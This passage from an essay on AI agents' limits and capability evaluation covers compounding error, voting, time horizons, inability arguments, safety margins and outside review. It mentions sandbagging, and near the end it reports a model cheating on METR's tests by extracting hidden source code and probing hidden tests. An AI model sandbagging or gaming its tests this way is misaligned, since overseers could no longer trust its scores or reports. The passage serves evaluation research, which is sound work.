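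Some budgets are more than most people can afford. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reported that Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The organisers worry that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. Large developers can spend even more. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by proofs that OpenAI published in a single batch of over 700. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so the increase from five to 17 is not due to a larger budget alone.

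Prices also fall. In First Proof's previous round, the OpenAI model solved five of ten problems for $117. Seven for $36 is less than a quarter of that cost per solution, though the comparison is rough because the problems were different. A developer deciding on safeguards for a model that may be in use for years should therefore allow for larger budgets than today's attackers can afford, particularly if it plans to publish the model's weights, which it cannot withdraw later.

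## Are there limits that no extra computing or better tools remove?

Some limits remain, but fewer than agents' failures might suggest. No computer can predict the toss of a fair coin, and no agent can report a fact it has no way of finding out. Most arguments for a more general limit on AI agents apply only to a single answer from a model, or to a model in one scaffold.

### Limits set by the task, the model and the test

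Researchers who study perception compare people with an "ideal observer", an imaginary device that makes the best possible use of the available information. Even an ideal observer makes mistakes when the information is incomplete. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms have one disease and 30 have another, and that nothing in their records distinguishes them. The best policy is to diagnose the commoner disease every time, which is right 70% of the time. In general, the highest possible accuracy is

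A = the sum over all x of P(x) × max P(y | x),

where x is what the agent can observe, y is a possible answer, and the maximum is over all the answers. A blood test that separates the two diseases would raise this ceiling for an agent able to order one. Better tools can therefore help with missing information, but not with an outcome that is truly random.

The limit lies in the model if another model could do better with the same information and tools, for example because it knows more or reasons more accurately. Further training may remove such a limit.

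The rules of a test can also lower a score, as the $300 limit did for Astra on the Erdős problems. A faulty answer key can keep even a perfect agent below 100%. Rules can also raise a score above the task's ceiling. If an agent gets five guesses at a coin toss and the test counts only the best one, the agent will score about 97%.

Any of these can produce the same flat curve, so the plateaus that McFadyen and colleagues measured do not by themselves show what causes the limit. To find out, an evaluator has to change something, such as the model, the information it receives or the scoring rule, and see whether the score changes.

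### How small errors add up

Long tasks seem to impose a limit of their own. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and every step has to be right, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

At 1,000 steps the chance is about one in 23,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. It underestimates the chance of success in work such as programming, where an agent can test what it has written.

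Even without feedback, extra computing can repair much of the damage. Suppose the model does each step three times and the scaffold takes the majority answer. A step now fails only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 0.9997^100, or about 97%, with no improvement in the model.

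Majority voting depends on independent errors, but three answers from one model are often wrong together because they come from the same training and may rest on the same factual error, ambiguous instruction or broken tool. If one step in a thousand is of a kind the model always gets wrong, no amount of voting can raise its chance of completing 100 typical steps above 90%, or 1,000 steps above 37%. Voting also lowers accuracy where the model is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

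### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves.

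Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results. The system repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

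1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the results are as follows:

| Lead required (k) | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | about 0% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

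Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote allows a task about a hundred times longer. This takes little extra computing, because a lead of four needs only about four calls per step on average.

For the real run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three. They had estimated that more advanced reasoning models would cost thousands of dollars more for the same reliability. The system made every move correctly.

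The weak point here was again the assumption that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both of two separate runs, which suggested that the assumption might hold. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds to settle. MAKER reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted answers and kept the long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected by chance.

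The result is strong evidence that a small error rate doesn't rule out very long tasks, but much weaker evidence about ordinary work. A short computer program can solve the puzzle, the steps are all alike, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. The division is important because if each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be fully correct, and the votes would almost never agree. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems are hard to break into small steps. Voting also can't supply a good plan if the model rarely produces one.

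### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) also separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This tests little besides the ability to keep going without a mistake.

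With a constant accuracy p per step and no corrections, the number of steps a model can complete at success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance at 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean that a model can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

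The models did worse than this formula predicts. Nearly all were close to perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy per turn declined as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own mistakes. To test this, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the long record was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. This makes sense for models trained to predict text, since a page of bad arithmetic is likely to continue with more bad arithmetic.

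Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the record helped models that did not reason. The apparent limit on long tasks was partly a result of how the models had been trained and what the scaffold put in their context.

Voting helped only marginally in this experiment, although it had worked so well in MAKER, the system built by Meyerson and colleagues. One likely reason is that all the voters read the same record, errors included, whereas each call in MAKER saw only the current position. Sinha and colleagues gained far more from letting the model write out its reasoning than from spending the same number of tokens on votes.

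They also gave leading models of 2025 many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,940. An ordinary benchmark of short questions would hardly distinguish these two rates.

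An adding exercise leaves out most of what makes real tasks hard, so Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled this kind of imitation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, because it is often unclear whether a step in a real task was a mistake.

### Do agents have a half-life?

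A constant rate of failure would also make time horizons easy to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls with task length as radioactive material decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at any other success rate follows directly, and for 80% it is

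T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 × T₅₀.

By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord's model, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

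The prediction fails badly for a later model. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its first suite of tasks. The formula then gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. At a constant failure rate, the agent would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, but it completed about 80%. The 50% horizon is uncertain because few tasks in the suite take several hours, but it would have to be only about 84 minutes to fit a constant failure rate.

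One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the hardest decisions come early. Hamilton (2026) fitted curves that allow the failure rate to change and found that it declined. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

However, variation among the tasks could produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its failure rate is constant within every task, yet its average success rate is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, the same as the figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths. At long lengths, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, so the average falls more slowly.

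These numbers are invented, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general result. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon on METR's type of curve, the same curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about 0.09, so we cannot tell from the curve alone which of these is happening.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If the rate falls during the task, the matching tasks should be more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice. In METR's data for the most capable models, Zhao's median estimates put the matching tasks at only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This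 suggests that the failure rate rises, whereas Hamilton and Ord concluded that it falls.

The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, though. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten leading models in METR's newer data. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for longer. If two-hour tasks are harder minute for minute, the same pattern would appear even if the rate stayed constant during each task. Zhao suggests testing agents on versions of the same task cut to different lengths, but METR's data do not include such versions.

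Voting and checking can raise an agent's maximum by repairing random slips spread across all tasks. If the failures are instead concentrated in certain tasks that the agent nearly always gets wrong, solving those tasks will take a better model, scaffold or source of information.

### Arguments from computational complexity

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a problem needs at least a certain amount of computation, whatever method is used. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, apply this idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N² × d operations regardless of the text's content. On their computer, a small Llama model used 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, easy or difficult.

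They conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this, such as listing every possible string of a given length or multiplying large matrices. They also argue that one agent often can't check another's work. For example, to confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a checker would have to compare about 6 × 10^16 routes.

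The operation count is right for a single pass, the computation that produces one token. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so a million-token answer involves about a million passes. Listing all the strings of a given length takes a very long answer, and the available computation grows with the answer's length. Sikka and Sikka doubt that long reasoning helps, partly because each step remains as limited as before. But a computer's individual instructions are also simple, and it can do complex work by carrying out billions of them. Their stronger reason is that models have far smaller reasoning budgets than many tasks would require. This is a practical limit that a larger budget would raise.

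The matrix example does not support the paper's conclusion even for a single pass. A prompt with two n × n matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so N² × d is at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ multiplications of the usual method. The model might still multiply the matrices badly, but the operation count doesn't prove that it must.

The argument is even weaker for agents, because an agent with a command line can write a program and run it. The proof doesn't cover the program's operations, which take place outside the model. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than a single model.

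Many answers are much easier to check than to find. An agent can confirm that a route is under 500 kilometres by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route exists is harder, but good algorithms can do this without comparing every route.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, give a more careful account of what a scaffold adds. Their example is determining whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to look up whether a street leads directly from one given junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions reached so far and queries the model about the streets leading out of each. With n junctions, it needs at most n² queries to determine whether a route exists.

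Gai and colleagues then ask whether a model could answer the whole question by itself. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer computes largely in parallel. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything such a model can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. If TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, no such model can answer the question correctly for every map in one pass.

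Written reasoning does not change this if its length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, n, because there are then few enough possible texts for a fixed-depth circuit to check them all at once. For example, with a two-symbol alphabet, there are only n³ possible texts of length 3 × log₂(n).

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.
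- The number of layers stays fixed as the maps get larger.
- The written reasoning stays very short. Today's reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens, and Gai and colleagues note that longer reasoning can remove the limit.
- The model has to be right on every map, including the most awkward ones. A model that fails on some very large map may still handle every map that anyone cares about.

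The experiments in the same paper support this reading. Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, in a scaffold that generates many solutions to a mathematics problem and combines them. The scaffold answered 43.6% of problems correctly, using 85 calls per problem. They then trained a copy of the model on records of the scaffold's successful runs to do the same work in one go, but its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In a separate 20-step arithmetic task, a model matched its scaffold once it had learned to write out 19 of the steps. That scaffold could check whether a step was correct, so some of its advantage came from the checking rather than the extra calls.

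### What remains for any agent

The arguments differ most in what they hold fixed.

| Argument | What it applies to | What could overcome the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | An agent with a fixed error rate that can't correct mistakes | Voting, checking, smaller steps |
| Ord's half-life | One model in one scaffold, on one suite of tasks | A better model or scaffold |
| Sikka and Sikka's operation count | A single pass | More tokens, more calls, running code |
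| Gai and colleagues' proof | A model of fixed depth with very short reasoning | A scaffold, longer reasoning, more layers |
| Missing information | Any agent with the same access | New sources of information |
| True chance | Any agent | Nothing |

Some limits are mathematical and apply to every agent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. An agent may still determine this for most of the programs it encounters.

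Other problems are solvable in principle but need an impractical amount of computation. A secret key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, and one a thousand times faster would still need about 10^16 years.

Even this limit applies to guessing the key, not to reading the message it protects. An agent might find the key in an unprotected file, exploit a mistake in the software, or trick an employee into handing it over. An agent might also avoid a limit in harmless work, since a delivery company rarely needs the shortest possible route and would be content with one that is 1% longer. To use a mathematical limit as evidence that an agent can't achieve some goal, an evaluator would also have to show that every way of achieving it runs into that limit.

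## Can testing show what an agent cannot do?

Mathematical proof can rarely rule out every way of achieving a goal, so developers who want to show that an agent can't do something dangerous mostly point to tests it failed. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, which claims that the system is safe in some respect because it can't cause the harm. The argument can be reasonable for a weak model, but tests are much better evidence that an agent can do a task than that it can't. One genuine success shows that the agent can do the task, whereas failures show only that it didn't do it with a particular scaffold, budget and set of prompts.

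### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose an agent attacks a test network 50 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The highest p for which this chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

An evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the agent succeeds no more than 5.8% of the time. But an agent that did succeed 5.8% of the time would have a 95% chance of breaking in at least once in another 50 attempts. More failures lower the figure slowly:

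| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance, at that rate, of at least one success in 50 new attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 10% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. If the attacker spends $4,000, as in the earlier example of 50 runs at $80 each, the evaluator must spend about $114,000.

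The 5.8% is the worst case that the data allow, not an estimate. Evaluators usually know more than the number of failures. A success rate near 5.8% on the full version of the attack would be surprising if the agent also failed at much easier versions, but not if it got within one step of the end in most attempts.

The calculation also applies only if the attacker uses the same set-up as the evaluator. The agent has a different p in a better scaffold, and repeating the old test a thousand times would not reveal it.

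### The case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* on the difficulty of showing what an agent cannot do. They accept that tests can establish lower bounds on an agent's abilities, since an agent that has found a certain kind of security flaw is clearly able to find it. But they deny that tests can establish upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an agent is already performing at its best.

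The main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, a common programming error that attackers can exploit. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several. The 5% result had therefore understated the model's maximum performance by a factor of at least 14.

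An agent might also acquire a missing skill during a task, because language models can learn from what they read in the prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that barely fails at each part of an attack could look safe and still reach the required level by learning this way. For instance, it might find a manual or work out its mistake from a series of error messages.

Taken strictly, the claim that tests can't set upper bounds would apply to many ordinary tests. Nobody can prove that a lock is impossible to pick, but a buyer still learns something from watching good locksmiths fail. Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests can be informative in this way where the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators then only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, even if they don't find everything it could ever do.

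A developer's evaluators have some advantages over attackers. They can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further for the task being tested. This probably puts them ahead of amateurs, but perhaps not ahead of a government with many specialists. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, since attackers can then do the same.

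Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem much worse for an agent acting on its own, because it might use abilities that its evaluators failed to draw out. Sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately fails tests, would make the problem even worse.

The warning against inferring inability from failed tests is a good one, but it is too strong as a general rule. An agent that loses track of two-hour tasks in five different scaffolds is unlikely to manage a two-week task when nobody is watching. The inference gets weaker as the agent gets closer to having the ability, which is also when a developer most needs to rely on it.

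An upper bound must also hold until the next test. Developers hope that a weaker ability will appear before a dangerous one and give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the dangerous ability might follow before the next scheduled test, or that one improvement might produce both at once. If time horizons double every four months and a developer tests every six, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. A result with a smaller margin than that could be out of date before the next test.

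### Adding a safety margin

METR addressed this problem in its 2024 example protocol for testing whether models could do serious harm autonomously. The evaluator estimates how much the measured score could rise with further elicitation, adds that amount, and compares the total with the lowest score at which an agent might plausibly be dangerous.

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The first level covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long. The evaluator averages the agent's success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get L. The score in hours is

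H = 4^L / 60.

An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none of the longer tasks, has L = 3.34 and H ≈ 1.7 hours.

To estimate how large the margin should be, METR (2024) measured the effect of elicitation on GPT-4 with 195 moderately easy tasks. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, scored 5% in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's version from June 2023 scored 30% in the same scaffold, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then improved the prompts and tools, had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used another version of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best one. These changes raised the score by another 8 points, to 38%.

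METR tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to work as an agent. The last 8 points of improvement were not statistically significant, but an 8-point safety margin may still be too small, because each score had an error of about 6 points either way. If the errors were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

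METR's results could have erred in either direction. METR had chosen some tasks partly because an earlier agent had succeeded at them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. But it had no direct access to the model's weights and did not try several obvious techniques. Few of its tasks involved dangerous abilities, where OpenAI might have left more room for easy improvement.

The size of the margin can decide whether an agent passes. In METR's scoring system, a gain of 8 points at each of four levels adds 0.32 to L and multiplies H by about 1.6, while a gain of 26 points at each level multiplies H by about 4.2. If the danger threshold is two hours and an agent scores 40 minutes, it passes with the smaller margin, which raises its score to 62 minutes, but fails with the larger one, which raises it to 2 hours 49 minutes.

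A developer could justify its margin by following the elicitation guidelines that accompany the protocol. In them, METR (2024) asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Because anyone can make such a declaration, METR suggests checking it by having another team try to beat the score, or by waiting and comparing the model's later performance with what the evaluators projected.

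Before a release, only a developer's own team can help test an agent's limits. If the team spends a month trying to improve the agent's performance and fails, METR regards that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents could make such gains easy a year later.

Comparing projections with later performance builds a track record, but slowly. If a developer's margin proved sufficient for ten models in a row, the formula for zero successes would still allow a chance of failure as high as 26% on the eleventh.

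The benefit of a larger token budget has also changed with newer models. In METR's experiment, performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have added very little. The models that AISI tested in 2025 and 2026 were still improving on cybersecurity tasks at 50 million tokens. A margin based on GPT-4 would therefore have left out the gains from larger budgets, one of the main ways to improve its successors' performance.

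A safety margin is therefore a judgement based on a few measurements. It is most convincing when the score is so low that adding any plausible margin would still leave it below the level of concern. In 2024, METR considered a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% unlikely for a model that scored below one hour, even if the developer later scaled it up by a factor of four. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Although METR calculates that horizon differently from the 2024 score, leading models are now well past the point where the one-hour rule could offer reassurance.

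### Running out of tasks that agents fail

A safety margin has to start from a measured score, and in 2026 those scores became less useful. A test is saturated when the best agents do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them or put an upper bound on their ability. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to set lower and upper bounds on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

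METR (2026) had enlarged its suite only a month earlier, from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which considerably narrowed the uncertainty about recent models. Opus 4.6 then succeeded on over 80% of the enlarged suite. Its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to about 60 hours.

The interval is wide because the agent failed so few tasks. If an agent fails 3 of 31 long tasks, for example, its true failure rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The evaluator must estimate from this range how much longer the tasks would need to be before the agent failed half of them.

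Choices in the analysis also matter more when there are few failures. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its statistical model. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and had less effect on older ones. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An agent that completes most of the long tasks can do at least that much, so the results still give a lower bound, but they can no longer show that the agent couldn't do far more.

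The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but measuring their length is expensive. METR mostly does this by paying skilled people to complete them. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of developing the tasks.

Large AI developers can afford that, so time is probably the bigger problem. If horizons double every four months, an agent with a 12-hour horizon will reach 32 hours in less than six months, perhaps before the new suite is ready. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, one participant estimates that most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two.

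Even an unsaturated suite would set a limit only for the kind of work it contains. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it applied the same method to visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent could also be better at some dangerous skill than at the tasks tested. METR acknowledged in its 2024 protocol that the tests would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but not very good with computers.

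### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic faced the same shortage of difficult tests when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Its threshold was the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

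METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained this result. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was practically zero.

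Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of the conversations. METR also objected that following up only the more worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the survey had 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

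The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the threshold, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR was also sceptical because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because agents might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but METR argues it could still speed up AI progress enormously and create the risks that concerned Anthropic.

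METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It considered the company's evidence inadequate and relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. Months of public use without such reports are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence about a more capable successor. A developer also can't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

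### When the task is at fault

Some failures are not evidence of an agent's limits because the task is broken. METR's guidelines mention tasks with incorrect scoring, missing files, or software libraries that are no longer available. In other cases, the instructions have two reasonable readings and the scoring accepts only one, or a website blocks the agent because it behaves like a bot. A person may also have information that makes the task easier but that the agent never receives.

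A few such tasks hardly affect the score of a weak agent. For a strong one, they can account for most of the remaining failures. Suppose that 25 tasks in a benchmark of 500 reject every solution, including correct ones:

| Success rate on the 475 sound tasks | Score on the benchmark | Share of failures due to broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
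| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, even a perfect agent can score only 95%. When three successive agents score 85.5%, 90.3% and 94.1% on such a benchmark, the third fails a tenth as many sound tasks as the first. The shrinking gains in score could still be mistaken for a sign that agents are approaching the limit of their ability. Most of the third agent's failures are on broken tasks, so those failures are not evidence that it lacks an ability.

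Broken tasks are a particular problem for claims about very high reliability. METR says it does not publish 99% time horizons partly because they are sensitive to such tasks.

Reading the failed runs can expose these faults. METR's 2024 protocol also suggests rescaling the results if perfect work could score only 90%, so that 90% counts as the maximum. But this requires evaluators to know how many tasks are broken, which they may not discover until an agent is good enough to solve nearly all the others.

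Mistakes that make an agent look too capable, such as scoring that accepts poor work, weaken the lower bound on what it can do. They are less dangerous when the argument is that the agent cannot do something, because they are more likely to make a developer too cautious than too confident.

### Other evidence of inability

Randomised trials, such as the one with novices in a biology laboratory, can still be informative after a model has saturated the benchmarks. But they take months, and models improve in the meantime. Like the fifty failed attacks, a trial that finds no benefit does not rule one out, since other people with more time or better tools might have benefited.

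Surveys are much faster, and better design would fix some of the faults in Anthropic's survey. METR recommends asking more people, using neutral wording, and offering an answer such as "below 1%" or letting respondents give any percentage. It also wants companies to report how long each person had used the model and with what access. Respondents could still be wrong. Employees know the work but have an interest in the outcome, while outside forecasters are more independent but may know little about the company's latest models.

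Letting outside assessors examine a company's internal evidence is a more promising approach. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and provided a guide to setting up its own scaffold, Codex.

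The missing survey answer shows why this access is useful. Readers of Anthropic's report could not have known about it, and METR learned of it only by corresponding with the company. An outside assessor can find errors like this and check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

The assessors still partly depend on the companies. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers provide access and tokens. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the survey review, though METR states that it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

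The review was also slow. It began in March 2026 and produced its final versions on 27 April, more than two months after Opus 4.6 was released. A review on that schedule can improve the next decision, but it comes too late to affect the release it covers.

Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving auditors the same access as the developer, including the ability to train the model further. They suggest that outsiders test first, the developer tests next, and the outsiders then review the developer's work and follow up. They don't think this solves the underlying problem. More access should raise the lower bound on what the agent can do and improve the safety margin, but it can't reveal an ability that nobody manages to draw out.

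Evaluators can also use unsolved problems, such as the Erdős conjectures. Models cannot have memorised a solution, and a batch of new problems can challenge several models at once. Each problem is useful only until someone publishes a solution, because later models may be trained on it. Epoch AI has published a similar argument for strategic games and very long software projects, two other kinds of test on which models may still have room to improve.

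These tests are useful for finding out how good the best agents are, but much less useful for showing that an agent is safe. To show that an agent can't cause a particular harm, a test has to show it failing at something the harm requires. Breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't require settling a famous conjecture, so an agent that fails at all 68 of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark might still be able to help a criminal do it. Harms rarely require solving an open math problem, and agents can already do many of the more ordinary tasks that they do require.

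If a developer can't find such a task, it can still act as though the model had the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart recommend setting limits well below the dangerous level and halting development when a model reaches one, until the developer has a more principled case for safety. This would sometimes hold back a harmless model. They also expect strong pressure to dismiss the result, since the developer could argue that the science of testing is immature.

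## What does a study of performance alone leave out?

A performance score usually records whether an agent got the result. It leaves out how the agent got there, how good the work was, and whether the agent would succeed again. An evaluator can often set these questions aside, but in one recent case METR had to decide how to treat the agent's conduct before it could state the score.

### Three time horizons for one model

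When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

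METR normally counts cheating as failure. For this model, it also worked out what the time horizon would be under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

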